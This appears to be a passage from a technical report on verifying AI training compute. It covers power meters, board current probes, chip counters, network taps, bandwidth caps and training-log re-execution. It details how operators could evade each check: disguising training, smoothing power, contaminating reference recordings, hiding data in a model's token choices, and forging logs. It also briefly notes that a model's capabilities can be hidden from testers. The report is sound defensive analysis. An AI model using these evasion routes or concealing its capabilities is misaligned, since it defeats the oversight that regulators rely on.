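Kimpson and colleagues don't test this case. The meter reading probably depends on how the developer divides the work. In one arrangement, all the chips generate text for a while and then all switch to updating the model. Only the updating stage has the usual training rhythm, and the detector averages its score over every frame. Suppose the best path scores 2 per frame during updating and 0.73 during generation. If updating takes 20% of the time, the average is 0.98, just above the threshold of 0.91. At 10%, it is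 0.86, and the detector misses the run. Short updating stages might also contain too few iterations to form a clear rhythm. Switching between the two stages would create its own rhythm, but if each stage lasted minutes, that rhythm would be far too slow for the detector's search band.

The other arrangement is to have some chips generate text all the time while others update the model. If a fifth of the chips do the updating, the swing is only a fifth as large as in a run that uses every chip for training. The text-generating machines also add noise, but if they work independently, much of it cancels out and the training rhythm may remain visible. In one simulated test, Kimpson and colleagues cut the large training run's share of the peak power to as little as a fifth, and the detector still caught the run every time. However, the rest of the power went to smaller training runs and fine-tuning,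 not to machines generating text.

A verifier could put a separate meter on the chips that update the model, where the rhythm in power use would be much clearer, but that meter would cover only part of the run. The rest would look like inference, and whoever writes a rule based on training computation would have to decide whether that part counts. If it does, the meter could miss most of the computation the rule covers.

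### Smoothing at the chip

Even a perfectly synchronized run may leave little trace at the meter if the operator smooths its power. Operators have strong reasons to do this even when they aren't hiding anything. Power plants and long transmission lines have natural frequencies at which they tend to oscillate, and a load that rises and falls at one of those frequencies can make the oscillation grow. In January 2019, a faulty generating unit in Florida whose output swung by about 200 MW set off an oscillation that stopped only when the plant's operators took the unit offline. Choukse and colleagues warn that a large training job could produce a bigger swing.

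Utilities may therefore limit how much a data center's power can vary. Choukse and colleagues give the example of a limit on swings between 0.1 and 20 Hz, which would cover the detector's entire search band. Smoothing a site's power to meet such a limit would also make training harder to detect at its meter.

| Method | Effect on the power swing | Where a meter could see the full swing |
|---|---|---|
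| Power floor in Nvidia's GB200 | Fills dips up to 90% of rated power | Nowhere |
| Google's TPU compiler | Cut the swing by nearly half in one test | Nowhere |
| Battery in each rack | Spreads sudden changes over 30 seconds or more | Between the battery and the servers |
| Battery for the whole site | Smooths slower changes | Anywhere between the battery and the racks |

Nvidia lets GB200 users set a minimum power level and limit how quickly power can rise or fall. Choukse and colleagues simulated a minimum of 90% of rated power on their recorded training job and found that the job used 10.5% more energy. The GB200 doesn't allow a higher minimum, and its power can briefly exceed the rating by 10%, so power can still swing by about 20% of the rating.

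Google uses software to smooth its TPUs' power draw. Its compiler, which translates AI programs into instructions for the chip, finds the points where the chips will synchronize and balances the work around them. Gan and Ranganathan say this reduced performance by less than 1% and slightly increased average power.

A swing half as large should still be detectable. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a filter in front of the meter. When it removed half the signal near the training cadence, the detection rate fell by no more than two percentage points. When it removed 90% or more around the middle of the search band, the rate fell to between 45% and 63%. The comparison with Google's compiler isn't exact, because the filter weakens everything at those frequencies, whereas the compiler weakens only the training job's swing and leaves any noise from other work at full strength.

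The more serious problem for a verifier is that the smoothing happens inside the chip, so moving the meter closer wouldn't reveal the missing power swings. Google also writes the compiler, so it could strengthen the smoothing with a software update. A verifier could have Google run a known training job with the usual smoothing and check whether the detector still finds it, but the verifier would need to repeat the test after every major update and have a way to confirm that the settings hadn't changed between tests.

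### Batteries and where to put the meter

Batteries smooth the power a site draws from outside without changing the power its chips use. They charge when the computers draw less and discharge when they draw more. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough battery between the chips and the meter could make the load look completely flat without slowing the training. The operator would have to pay for the equipment, the energy lost on each cycle, and the wear from charging and discharging about once a second.

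In this case the verifier can move the meter to the other side of the battery, where the power still swings, or meter the battery itself. To flatten a load that rises and falls once a second, the battery has to charge and discharge once a second too, so its own power shows the training rhythm.

How close the meter must be to the computers depends on where the battery is. A battery at the site's substation doesn't smooth the power inside the building, so a meter at the entrance to each computing hall would be enough. Jensen and colleagues think it's better to put batteries in the racks, partly because a site battery doesn't protect equipment inside the building from power swings. They built a 10 kW prototype that smooths the rack's power draw and fits into existing data centers without changes to the training software. With such a battery in every rack, neither the hall meter nor a meter on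 a row of racks would show the training rhythm.

The verifier would then have to measure power inside the racks, between the batteries and the servers. A site with 91 MW of computing equipment in 100 kW racks has about 900 racks. A synchronized job produces the same rhythm in every rack it uses, so the verifier might not need to meter them all. A random selection would probably include some racks from any large run.

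## Sensors on the rack and the board

A meter between a rack's battery and its servers is much closer to the chips than a meter at the edge of the property. A verifier could get even closer by clamping a probe onto the cable that feeds a single accelerator board, or by reading the counters inside the chip. The table compares the options for the 100 MW example site, which has 60,600 chips in about 900 racks.

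| Sensor | Who controls the reading | Readings per second | Number needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site meter | Verifier, if it owns the meter | About 10 | One for each incoming supply |
| Row or rack meter | Verifier, if it owns the meter | About 10 | About 900, at one per rack |
| Probe on a board's supply cable | Verifier, if it owns the probe | 200,000 to 10 million | Up to 60,600 |
| Counter inside the chip | Operator | One to a few tens | No new sensors, but protection in all 60,600 chips |

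A rack meter measures the combined power of about 67 chips, and an electrician can install it without opening the servers. A board probe has to be installed inside the server. Kimpson and colleagues expect that verifiers will rarely get such access, so they designed their detector for a slower meter at the rack or the site's input.

The verifier has to open the server, but then gets a separate reading for each board, so other work in the building can't mask the signal. The probe is also fast enough to show the stages within a single training step.

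### A probe on the supply cable

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a coil around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and sampled the current about ten million times a second. They made 930 recordings of five seconds each. Of these, 680 came from 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, with ten recordings of each model for inference and ten for each of three kinds of training. The other 250 came from 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle GPU.

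Their classifier first separated recordings of AI work from other recordings, then separated training from inference. It was right 97% of the time on language models that were not in its training data. Guessing "training" every time would have been right for 55% of the recordings.

The classifier works because a training step has stages that inference lacks. Both run the model forward on data, but training then works backward through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, and updates the parameters. Memory speed probably limits the update, which makes it quieter than the other stages, and the probe picks up the difference. Nearly all the signal was below 20,000 cycles per second. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256, accuracy was still about 95%, so a much slower probe might be enough.

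Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference in four ways. A classifier trained without any disguised examples caught 30% to 100% of the disguised training, depending on the disguise. They then trained the classifier on three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It caught at least 99% of the training when the fourth was one of the three easier disguises, but only 48–88% when it was the hardest. Adding a rule that checks for the parameter update itself raised detection of the hardest disguise to at least 98%. But they wrote that rule already knowing the hardest disguise, so its success is weak evidence that it would catch disguises nobody has thought of yet.

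The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. At those rates, a run that normally takes 60 days would take between 83 and 195 days.

The inference recordings were all made while models processed prompts, so they leave out the word-by-word generation of answers, which takes up much of the time in a real chatbot service.

### Counters inside the chip

Rahman and Tajdari covered far more hardware, because reading a counter requires no new equipment. Their 1,404 runs included 162 workloads on nine GPU models, from laptop cards to Nvidia's B200. Using readings taken once a second, their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy.

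No single reading would have been enough to identify training. In a separate test on an H100, 101 of 286 non-training workloads had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range for training. The classifier therefore has to use how the readings change over time.

Rahman and Tajdari then ran five rounds of inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to catch them, ending with 20 families of disguise. When they tested the classifier on a family left out of its examples, it usually caught more than 90% of the disguised training. For the two families in which the evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier, it caught 87% and 43%, the lowest rate for any family. Once the classifier's examples included these disguises too, it caught them all.

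Both studies suggest that a verifier can reliably catch the disguises it knows about but may miss a new one, which an operator can develop in private without having to share examples.

The 98.2% result also assumes hardware that stops the operator from tampering with the counters. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, that hardware does not exist yet. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that no improvement in the classifier would expose forged or replayed readings.

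A meter further from the chip can sometimes detect activity that the GPU's counters miss. In Rahman and Tajdari's smart-plug test, the parts of the computer other than the GPU drew 68–80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work. That rose to 180–230 watts under some disguises, because the disguise kept the main processor busy. The plug's reading includes that processor's power, but the GPU's counters don't cover it. A verifier with access to the counters would still benefit from a rack meter.

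### Comparing a chip with its declared work

A classifier that learns from examples of training can detect disguised training only as well as the verifier can guess the disguises. Scher and Thiergart propose instead that the verifier get temporary access to the operator's hardware, record what the permitted work looks like, and later flag anything that differs from those recordings. To avoid detection, an operator then has to make hidden training look like a particular declared workload, which is harder than making it look unlike training.

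Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 with a probe on its supply cable. The declared work consisted of a small language model generating text, the same model reading prompts, and the GPU sitting idle. Kimpson divided the recordings into five-second windows, summarized each window in 25 numbers, and fitted a model that scores how unlike the declared work a window is. A window raises a flag if

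score > threshold,

where the threshold is the score that 95% of a separate set of declared windows fall below. Neither the model nor the threshold depends on any example of training.

The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor, which raises an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows are flagged. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. The shortest episode lasted about five seconds.

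The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for more than eight of those hours. It generated text for only 28 minutes and never processed prompts. There were no alarms in those 28 minutes, but with so little data the true rate during text generation could be as high as six an hour. The margin was also narrow, with a threshold of 0.629 and a lowest score of 0.658 in the hidden run that most resembled declared work.

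An alarm from this monitor means that the GPU did something undeclared, which may not be training. When the GPU ran ordinary but undeclared non-AI programs, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. That alarm rate is acceptable only if the rules require the operator to declare every kind of job.

### When the reference is wrong

The monitor's reference consists of recordings of permitted work, some used to fit the model and others to set the threshold. Kimpson tested what happens when a kind of declared work is missing from one or both sets.

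| Work used to fit the model | Work used to set the threshold | Threshold | Hidden training episodes | Alarms on declared work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating text, reading prompts, idle | Generating text, idle | 0.629 | All 188 detected | One in 8.8 hours |
| Generating text | Generating text | 0.569 | Alarm already on at the start of 164 | On for 99.97% of idle time |
| Generating text | Generating text, idle | 0.786 | All 188 missed | None |

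In the middle row, the monitor flags idle time as suspicious because it has no record of it. This monitor is useless, but its constant alarms make the mistake obvious. The last row is more dangerous. Idle time still scores high because the model has never learned it, so the threshold has to rise until most idle windows fall below it. At that level, training falls below it too, and the verifier sees no more alarms than a working monitor would raise.

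An operator could cause the same failure on purpose by running some training while the verifier records the reference. The threshold is the score that 95% of windows fall below, so it rises into the range of training scores once training makes up about 5% of the windows. In Kimpson's test, 90 seconds of training (18 windows) was enough to make the monitor miss the hidden run that most resembled declared work. Including training in the recordings used to fit the model can also make the monitor miss training, because the model learns to treat it as permitted.

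A verifier can test for these failures with a positive control, running work it knows to be training and checking that the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged all of Kimpson's ordinary training, whereas the monitor in the last row flagged 0.17%. The control is less reliable against deliberate contamination. With those 18 windows in the reference, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but missed the hidden run entirely. A useful control has to resemble the declared work as closely as the hidden training does, so the verifier needs examples of well-disguised training to test the monitor, though not to build it.

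The reference also has to cover several days. In a smaller experiment, Kimpson built references from about four minutes of text generation on a single day. On average, these references flagged 29% of the text generation recorded on other days, even though the workload was nominally the same.

### Puzzles for an untrusted GPU

A verifier with no probe and no trustworthy counters could still send the chip a puzzle and time the answer. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) tests four versions of this, assuming that the operator may have tampered with both the GPU and its host computer. Three of the puzzles make the GPU calculate. If the GPU is also running a language model, the two jobs compete and the answer arrives later.

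The fourth tests memory. The verifier fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and, at unpredictable moments, sends a question that the GPU can answer only by processing those data. If the operator has moved the data to the host computer to make room for something else, the answer takes over 350 milliseconds longer. A language model with 72 billion parameters was too big to fit in memory alongside the data, so the verifier could detect it from the delay.

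The calculation puzzles draw extra power and slow down legitimate work. The memory test hardly affects speed, but it fills most of the H100's memory, which an operator running large models would want to use. Monfared and colleagues don't set formal thresholds or measure how often the tests would raise false alarms. The tests show only that a GPU is busy or its memory is full, and inference could cause either.

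To stop some other machine from answering, Monfared and colleagues propose checking for tiny rounding differences that identify the model of GPU. These can't tell one H100 from another, so an operator running its own fleet of thousands of identical chips could let an idle one answer for a busy one. The memory test limits this, since each H100 has room for only one 60-gigabyte block. The verifier would learn that enough chips were free somewhere in the fleet, but not which ones.

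### From one card to a fleet

Gargiulo and Kulp used one GPU, Kimpson used one, and Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight at a time. If every chip at the example site raised false alarms at Kimpson's rate of one every 8.8 hours, the verifier would get about 165,000 a day.

That number is manageable if the alarms are brief and unrelated, because the verifier could ignore isolated alarms and investigate only when thousands of chips stay in alarm together. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip, a large training run of 10^25 FLOP over 90 days needs about 3,200 chips, all of which would be in alarm for most of that time.

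However, false alarms on different boards would sometimes share a cause. If the operator released a new model or updated its serving software, the current might change on thousands of boards at once, and the monitor would react as it would to a large hidden run. The verifier would have to record a new reference after each change, with the same precautions as before. Kimpson tested three kinds of declared work on one small model and did not measure how the reference grows as the list of declared work gets longer.

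Google's list of workloads would be very long, covering Search, advertising, many versions of Gemini, and whatever outside customers run on rented TPUs. Google can't declare those customers' jobs in detail, because cloud providers don't normally inspect them. The check against recorded work is therefore better suited to a building that serves a few known models than to a general-purpose cloud.

The verifier might hope to save money by fitting probes to a sample of boards. A run on 3,200 of 60,600 chips occupies 5.3% of them, so a random sample of 100 boards would miss it with a probability of only

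(1 − 0.053)^100 ≈ 0.4%.

This works only if the operator doesn't know which boards are in the sample. Anyone who opens a server can see the probe, and the operator decides which chips run which jobs, so it could put the hidden run on the other 60,500. The verifier could put identical sealed boxes on every board and a working probe in only some of them, but it would still have to open every server.

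Data storage is a smaller problem. Kimpson's probe produces about 400 kilobytes a second, which comes to 2 petabytes a day for the whole site. A small computer beside each board could reduce every window to its 25 numbers and discard the rest. The verifier would then have to protect those computers too, which would add to the costs Baker and colleagues already expect for making and installing the sensors and running a trusted cluster.

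### What carries over to TPUs

None of these studies tested a TPU. The three stages of a training step come from the mathematics of training, so they also occur on TPUs and probably leave some trace in the current. Nobody has published how strong that trace is.

A classifier trained on Nvidia GPUs might not recognize it. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was at least 99.4% accurate on a GPU model left out of its training data, but only when that data covered the eight others, all from Nvidia. When it was trained on examples from a single consumer GPU, its accuracy on data-center GPUs was often below 50%.

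Classifiers can fail on new recordings even when the hardware matches. Kimpson rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers from their data and ran them on new recordings from the same model of GPU. The version trained on disguises caught every hidden run in the test but flagged all of the prompt reading as training. The version trained without disguises flagged only 2.4% of the prompt reading but missed one hidden run completely. Differences in the recording equipment may explain some of these errors. A verifier of TPUs would have the same problem on a larger scale, because the chip, the software and probably the power supply would be different.

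Recording the reference on the monitored TPUs avoids the need for a classifier that works across chips, but the verifier must trust Google to run only declared work during the recording, on chips and system software that Google designed. Baker and colleagues suggest recording permitted work on the verifier's own hardware. That has become more realistic now that Google sells TPU systems to customers for their own data centers, but the recordings would have to match the chips in Google's buildings.

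Two details could also weaken the signal. A board probe would measure a TPU's current after Google's compiler has smoothed it. The smoothing targets swings that last seconds, so faster changes within a training step may remain, but nobody has checked. And if several TPUs share one supply cable, the probe would measure their combined current, which Kimpson did not test.

### Is a probe on every board still an alternative?

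Board probes cost little compared with the chips they monitor. Assuming $500 per installed probe, 60,600 probes would cost about $30 million. Replacing the same number of chips with a version that has built-in meters would cost about $1.8 billion, at the $30,000 per H100 that Baker and colleagues assume. Probes can also go on chips already in use.

The greater drawback of board probes is the access they require. Gargiulo and Kulp expect the regulator would need physical access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence on site. Staff often open servers for repairs, and the verifier would have to inspect and reseal the probe after each repair. Much of the appeal of monitoring from outside the chip is that it leaves the operator's machines alone, which board probes don't do.

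Sensors on the rack and the board remain independent of the chip's designer, which matters most when the designer also runs the fleet. A probe on the cable belongs to the verifier and needs no secret key inside the chip. It is therefore an alternative to an on-chip feature for checking what kind of work the chip is doing, and possibly a better one. The probe can't replace a meter that counts operations, because the coils in these studies register only changes in current, and even a perfect energy reading would bound the amount of computation only loosely. A recording that matches the declared work also doesn't show which model's parameters were on the chip.

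On present evidence, a verifier could reasonably try board probes in a building that uses Nvidia GPUs to serve a short list of models, provided it can supervise the reference recordings. Before trying them on Google's fleet, someone would have to test a probe on a TPU and publish the results.

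## Network traffic: which machines work together and what leaves the site

A probe on a board's supply cable can show that the board is training a model, but not which other boards are training the same one. A verifier needs that information to catch a firm that splits a large training run between sites to stay below a threshold. Machines training the same model have to keep exchanging data, so their network traffic could show that they are working together.

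### Three places to observe traffic

The fastest links in an AI data center, such as Nvidia's NVLink, join accelerators within a server or a closely connected group. Slower links join the racks through network switches. The site's outside connection carries all data that enters or leaves, including users' questions, the answers, and data for the company's other sites.

| Place | Typical speed | What volume and timing can show | What only the contents can show |
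|---|---|---|---|
| Between chips | Terabytes per second | Which chips exchange data, and how regularly | The programs the chips run, the model's parameters, intermediate results |
| Between racks | About 100 GB per second for each server | Which racks work together | Updates to the model, some programs and training data |
| Outside connection | 100 Gbit/s for each link | How much data the site exchanges with each destination | Questions, answers, copies of models |

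Encryption makes the contents of network traffic unreadable unless the operator shares its keys, but it leaves the volume and timing visible. Regular exchanges among thousands of chips suggest training, because groups of chips that answer users separately exchange little data with each other. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a very large model may need several racks to answer a question. The operator can also obscure the pattern by sending meaningless data or spreading real data evenly over time. If the operator has declared a training run, volume and timing can't show whether the machines are training the declared model or another one of the same size.

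### Sampling the traffic between machines

Baker and colleagues propose putting a network tap on every accelerator, or at least on every server. The operator and the verifier would agree on a simple, open design, scan the finished devices for hidden parts, and take apart a random sample. They would also keep the taps off the internet, making it hard for the verifier to copy the operator's data or use the taps for sabotage.

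Each tap records a random sample of the data passing through it. Keeping all of it is impractical because a link carrying 100 GB per second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. The 100 MW example site would have about 7,600 servers with eight chips each. If every server's tap kept only a millionth of a 100 GB/s stream, the site would still produce about 65 TB of samples a day.

The verifier analyzes the samples on a trusted cluster. The samples include kernels, the small programs that tell an accelerator what to calculate. The verifier reruns some kernels to confirm that the chip's instructions do what the operator claims. It must then establish that the machines ran the declared program and nothing else.

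Nobody has solved that last problem. One approach is to work out which kernels and data the declared program should produce, probably with a compiler that both sides trust. Another is to reconstruct the program from the samples. Google writes the compiler for TPUs, so a verifier would have to audit that compiler before using it to predict the kernels.

The taps are also useless for this purpose if the verifier can't decrypt the traffic. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator could share its keys only with chips it supervises, or leave the traffic unencrypted, though this might weaken its protection against theft.

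Tapping individual chips would be very difficult because engineers would have to modify some of the fastest connections in the machine, many of them proprietary or packaged together with the chip. Tapping servers is more realistic because their connections are slower and have more open specifications, but server taps miss any data exchanged within a server. Baker and colleagues think server taps may work better as a supplement to re-execution than as an independent guarantee. These taps could still help detect a large hidden training run, because thousands of chips can't train one model without sending data between servers.

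### How much data a training run moves

Suppose two sites train a model with 10^12 parameters. Each site has a full copy and processes its own share of the training data, and the sites combine their updates after every step. At 2 bytes per parameter, each site has to send 2 TB per step. A 100 Gbit/s link carries 12.5 GB per second, so the transfer takes 160 seconds. If the computing in each step takes 5 seconds and the machines wait for the transfer, they are idle 97% of the time. The operator would need 32 such links to send 2 TB in 5 seconds.

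The operator can avoid most of this traffic by combining updates less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each group of machines trains separately for many steps before merging its results with the other groups' results. The table shows the effect in the example, assuming transfers no longer delay the computing.

| How the sites exchange updates | Data sent each way | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model after every step | 2 TB every 5 seconds | 3,200 Gbit/s |
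| Whole model after every 100 steps | 2 TB every 500 seconds | 32 Gbit/s |
| A hundredth of the model after every step | 20 GB every 5 seconds | 32 Gbit/s |
| A hundredth of the model after every step, compressed 100-fold | 0.2 GB every 5 seconds | 0.32 Gbit/s |

Sending the whole model every 100 steps would fill a 100 Gbit/s link for 160 seconds out of every 500, an obvious pattern at the site boundary. Sending it in small pieces keeps the average rate the same but makes the flow almost constant. The last row follows a rough estimate by Scher and Thiergart, who expect that developers could combine a 100-fold reduction in traffic from less frequent exchanges with another from compression. The compression result they rely on comes from fine-tuning, so it may not hold for a full training run.

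Even 32 Gbit/s might not stand out at a busy site. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) write in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that chatbots often send each token (a word or part of one) separately, in packaging of about 200 bytes. They assume that each chip in a large cluster generates 2,000 tokens a second. At that rate, answers from the example site's 60,600 chips would use about 194 Gbit/s. In an older test of Meta's Llama 3.1 that Scher and Thiergart cite, each chip generated only about 60 tokens a second, which would bring the site's total down to 6 Gbit/s. A verifier who didn't know how fast the chips generate text couldn't tell from the total whether it included hidden updates.

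The destinations might be more revealing, because answers go to many users while updates go back and forth between the same few sites. But a company like Google has many ordinary reasons to move data between its data centers, so the verifier would still need to find out what the data were.

### Google's work on training across distant sites

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google, 2026) describes a version of DiLoCo in which groups of machines, called learners, don't have to wait for each other. Each learner trains its own copy of the model, split into 24 fragments. At every step, the learner sends one fragment to a central program and receives another. The program merges whatever fragments have arrived, without waiting for slow or broken learners.

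This reportedly takes about a hundredth of the bandwidth of conventional training. In the trillion-parameter example, sending one of 24 fragments every 5 seconds would require about 133 Gbit/s each way, before compression.

The resulting models were about as good as conventionally trained ones. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained with eight learners, averaged 69.8 on a set of text tests, compared with 70.1 for conventional training. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that run took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/300 of the European Union's threshold. Douillard and colleagues argue that the method compares better with conventional training as models grow, but the largest model they tested had 9 billion parameters, which is below frontier size.

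Learners can also join and leave during a run. Douillard and colleagues started with four learners and intermittently added twelve more, to simulate spare chips becoming available at night. This cut training time by 38% without increasing the total computation. They also combined two generations of TPU in a single run. An operator could therefore build a large run from spare capacity at several sites, and the set of sites could change from day to day. A verifier watching only one site might see what looked like a small, occasional job.

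Power meters might still detect the training rhythm within each learner, even though the learners are not synchronized with one another. The verifier could then use network traffic to check whether the training detected at several sites belonged to one run.

### Slowing the connections between chips

A verifier could also restrict the network without having to interpret its traffic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Article VII would let the treaty's technical body limit the bandwidth and delay of connections between chips. Chips joined by slow connections could still answer users, but training a large model on them would take too long to be worthwhile.

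Scher and Thiergart sketched such a limit for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They divide the chips into pods of 128 H100s, with fast links inside each pod and very slow connections outside it. Conventional training would require each pod to exchange 131 GB of updates per second in each direction. Inference needs only about 85 KB of tokens per second, or 1.5 million times less.

Less frequent exchanges and compression narrow this gap. If each cuts the required bandwidth by a factor of 100, training needs 13.1 MB per second. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest a cap of 1 Mbit/s, or 125 KB per second, which is enough to carry the tokens but makes the compressed updates about 100 times too slow. An exchange that should take about 10 minutes would take 18 hours. They also consider dividing the model's layers among the pods, so that each pod passes intermediate results to the next. Even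 with 100-fold compression, that arrangement would process only about 1,250 tokens per second, about 2,000 times slower than Llama's actual training.

Pod size limits what the operator can train inside a single pod. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip, 128 chips would need 226 days to reach the draft treaty's threshold of 10^24 FLOP and about six years to reach 10^25. A verifier could therefore rule out large conventional runs by checking the wiring, without reading any traffic or relying on on-chip features.

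The limit would make some legitimate work harder. Loading Llama 3.1 into a pod at 1 Mbit/s would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would allow a fast connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. An operator could use those periods to exchange training updates between pods, but each pod would have to train alone for about 28,000 steps in between. In the experiments they cite, a model with 1.1 billion parameters already did worse with 500 steps between exchanges than with conventional training. Pods that generate images or video might also need a higher limit and closer supervision.

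The more serious weakness is that some training produces network traffic that looks like inference. When a developer generates artificial training data, most of the computation may go into writing text, which the cap allows. Reinforcement learning has the same problem, because the operator could generate text in many slow pods, send it to a few fast machines that update the model, and distribute the new version during the next fast period.

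The verifier would also have to make sure the slow cable was the only connection. Scher and Thiergart warn that a hidden radio link as fast as a 5G phone connection could be enough for distributed training, and suggest enclosing each pod in metal mesh that blocks radio signals.

### Fingerprinting what crosses the boundary

Cankaya and colleagues propose a device for the site's outside connection that would make it hard to export the results of hidden work. Data typically arrive encrypted, and the site's gateway decrypts them before passing them to the computers. The device would sit just inside that gateway, hash all the data going in or out, and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator stores the data.

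The verifier can later choose some hashes at random and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility. Re-running the declared work there can show whether it would have produced that data. The operator can't substitute other data, because the hashes wouldn't match. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have about a 96% chance of catching at least one false record. If traffic stays encrypted inside the site, the device hashes the encrypted data, and the operator has to store the keys too.

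Optical splitters divide the light in a fiber so that the operator and the verifier each get a copy of the signals. Each can then check the other's equipment without having to trust its processors. The operator can confirm that the verifier receives only hashes, and the verifier can confirm that nobody has altered them.

An operator might try to hide messages in parts of the traffic that the hashes don't cover, such as spare fields in packet headers or the timing of packets. The device prevents this by overwriting those fields and releasing packets on a fixed schedule. Hiding data in a model's answers is harder to prevent. A language model often has several reasonable choices for the next word, and the operator could encode data in which one it picks. Re-execution would expose most of this, but chips round numbers slightly differently, so some hidden data could go undetected. Cankaya and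 colleagues consider this by far the largest remaining leak.

The device has been simulated in software but not built. It works only if physical monitoring rules out every other connection to the site.

In a self-operated fleet, a hidden model might never have to leave the site. Google could train it in the same building where it serves users, so only the answers would cross the boundary. The device would still record those answers, but the verifier would have to rerun enough of them to notice that they didn't come from the declared model.

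### When the operator designs the network

Google designs the links between its TPUs and uses optical circuit switches to connect groups of them. These switches redirect light from one fiber to another without reading the data it carries. Google can therefore change which TPUs work together without moving cables. An inspector who traced the fibers into a switch would learn which connections were possible, but would need Google's records to find out which ones the switch had made the week before.

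A verifier could attach optical splitters to those fibers. Even without decoding the signals, it might be able to tell which groups had exchanged data and for how long, unless the links send the same amount of light when idle as when busy. To read the contents, it would need Google's data format and any encryption keys. Copper connections would require a different kind of tap.

Tapping only the links between TPUs would let a verifier see each learner training in Google's newer method, but not the traffic that combines several learners into one run. The updated parameters go from the TPUs to the memory of their host computers, which send them in fragments over the general data-center network. The program that merges the fragments runs on machines without accelerators.

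The bandwidth cap also works poorly for Google's pods. Cankaya and colleagues note that a pod can contain thousands of TPUs. If 4,000 chips each sustained 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, they would reach 10^25 FLOP in 72 days without exchanging any updates with machines outside the pod. The cap would work only if the verifier split the pod into much smaller groups. This could be easier where optical switches connect the groups, but the verifier would have to stop Google from reconnecting the groups in software, perhaps by unplugging fibers and sealing the sockets.

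The site may not connect to the outside at a single point either. Google's Espresso system, which handles its traffic with other networks, spreads the processing over ordinary servers. Cankaya and colleagues expect their device to need a similar design, perhaps with a unit for each pod. Each unit would need hardware that the verifier can check, because hashing software running on Google's servers would only produce another of the operator's records.

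All of these methods depend on an accurate map of the wiring. The draft treaty would require each country to register its AI chips and the connections between them, and to update the register at least every 90 days. Google would have to supply this information for its own fleet. Customers who have TPU systems in their own data centers could confirm how a standard rack is wired, and suppliers could say how many cables and switches they delivered, but neither could say how Google had connected the racks in its own buildings.

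Inspectors would have to trace those connections themselves, then use seals and cameras to detect later changes. They would have to include even slow cables, because the compressed updates in the trillion-parameter example need only 0.32 Gbit/s, which an ordinary office network cable can carry.

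## Identity: which model was trained and on what

A verifier with a complete map of the wiring could determine which machines trained together, but not what they trained on. A rule might forbid training on instructions for cyberattacks, or require certain safety tests before release. To check such rules, the verifier has to establish identity, meaning which model, data, code and safety tests a computation involved.

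### Two runs with the same readings

Suppose an operator trains a trillion-parameter model twice, on the same chips, with the same code and the same number of steps. The first run uses only permitted data. In the second, forbidden material on cyberattacks replaces 5% of the text. Developers usually cut text into blocks of a fixed length, so each step processes the same amount of text in both runs. The chips do the same number of operations and pause to exchange updates at the same moments. The updates contain different values but are the same size. Power, cooling and traffic volume would therefore match.

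The A100 measurements showed that a chip's energy use can change with the data it processes, but those tests included artificial extremes such as multiplying zeros. Energy use should differ far less between two large collections of ordinary text, and nobody has shown that a meter could distinguish them.

Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that beneficial and criminal training need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Testing the finished model isn't enough either. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) warn in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a developer can hide a model's capabilities from outside testers. They add that testers can aim their tests better if they know the training data.

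### Committing to a log

The verifier therefore needs an account of the run from the operator that it can check. In proof-of-learning, a method from 2021, the trainer saves checkpoints of the model's parameters at intervals and records the data used between them. The verifier then repeats part of the training. *SciCheck* (2026) reports that other researchers later forged such logs with less computation than honest training would have taken. Choi and colleagues set a stricter goal, proof-of-training-data, which should also stop a cheat willing to use more computation than the original run.

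Combining their proposal with those in the RAND working paper gives a procedure with five steps:

1. Before training, the operator sends the verifier hashes of its code, settings and data. The two sides then generate a random seed that determines the starting parameters and the order of the data.
2. During training, the operator saves a checkpoint at the end of each segment and immediately sends its hash.
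3. After training, the verifier picks segments at random. The operator brings the matching checkpoints and data to the trusted cluster, which confirms that they fit the hashes.
4. For each segment, the cluster starts from the earlier checkpoint, trains on the declared data, and compares the result with the later checkpoint.
5. Sensors at the site check that the declared runs account for the chips' activity.

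Neither side should be able to choose the seed. Cankaya and colleagues use a suitable coin-flip protocol in their network device, in which each side commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and a fixed rule combines them.

Without the last step, the operator could carry out both runs from the example and declare only the permitted one, and every sampled segment would pass. Compute accounting limits the computation available for a second run, but only to within the error of the power readings. Checking each chip's supply current might reduce that error if the reference recordings are genuine. Baker and colleagues point out that accounting also limits how much computation the operator can use to forge a log.

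Re-execution tests whether the log is faithful, meaning that the declared work produces the declared result. The log must also be unique, so that the operator cannot produce a different log that ends in the same model. Otherwise, the operator could claim that training started from the finished parameters.

### How many segments to check

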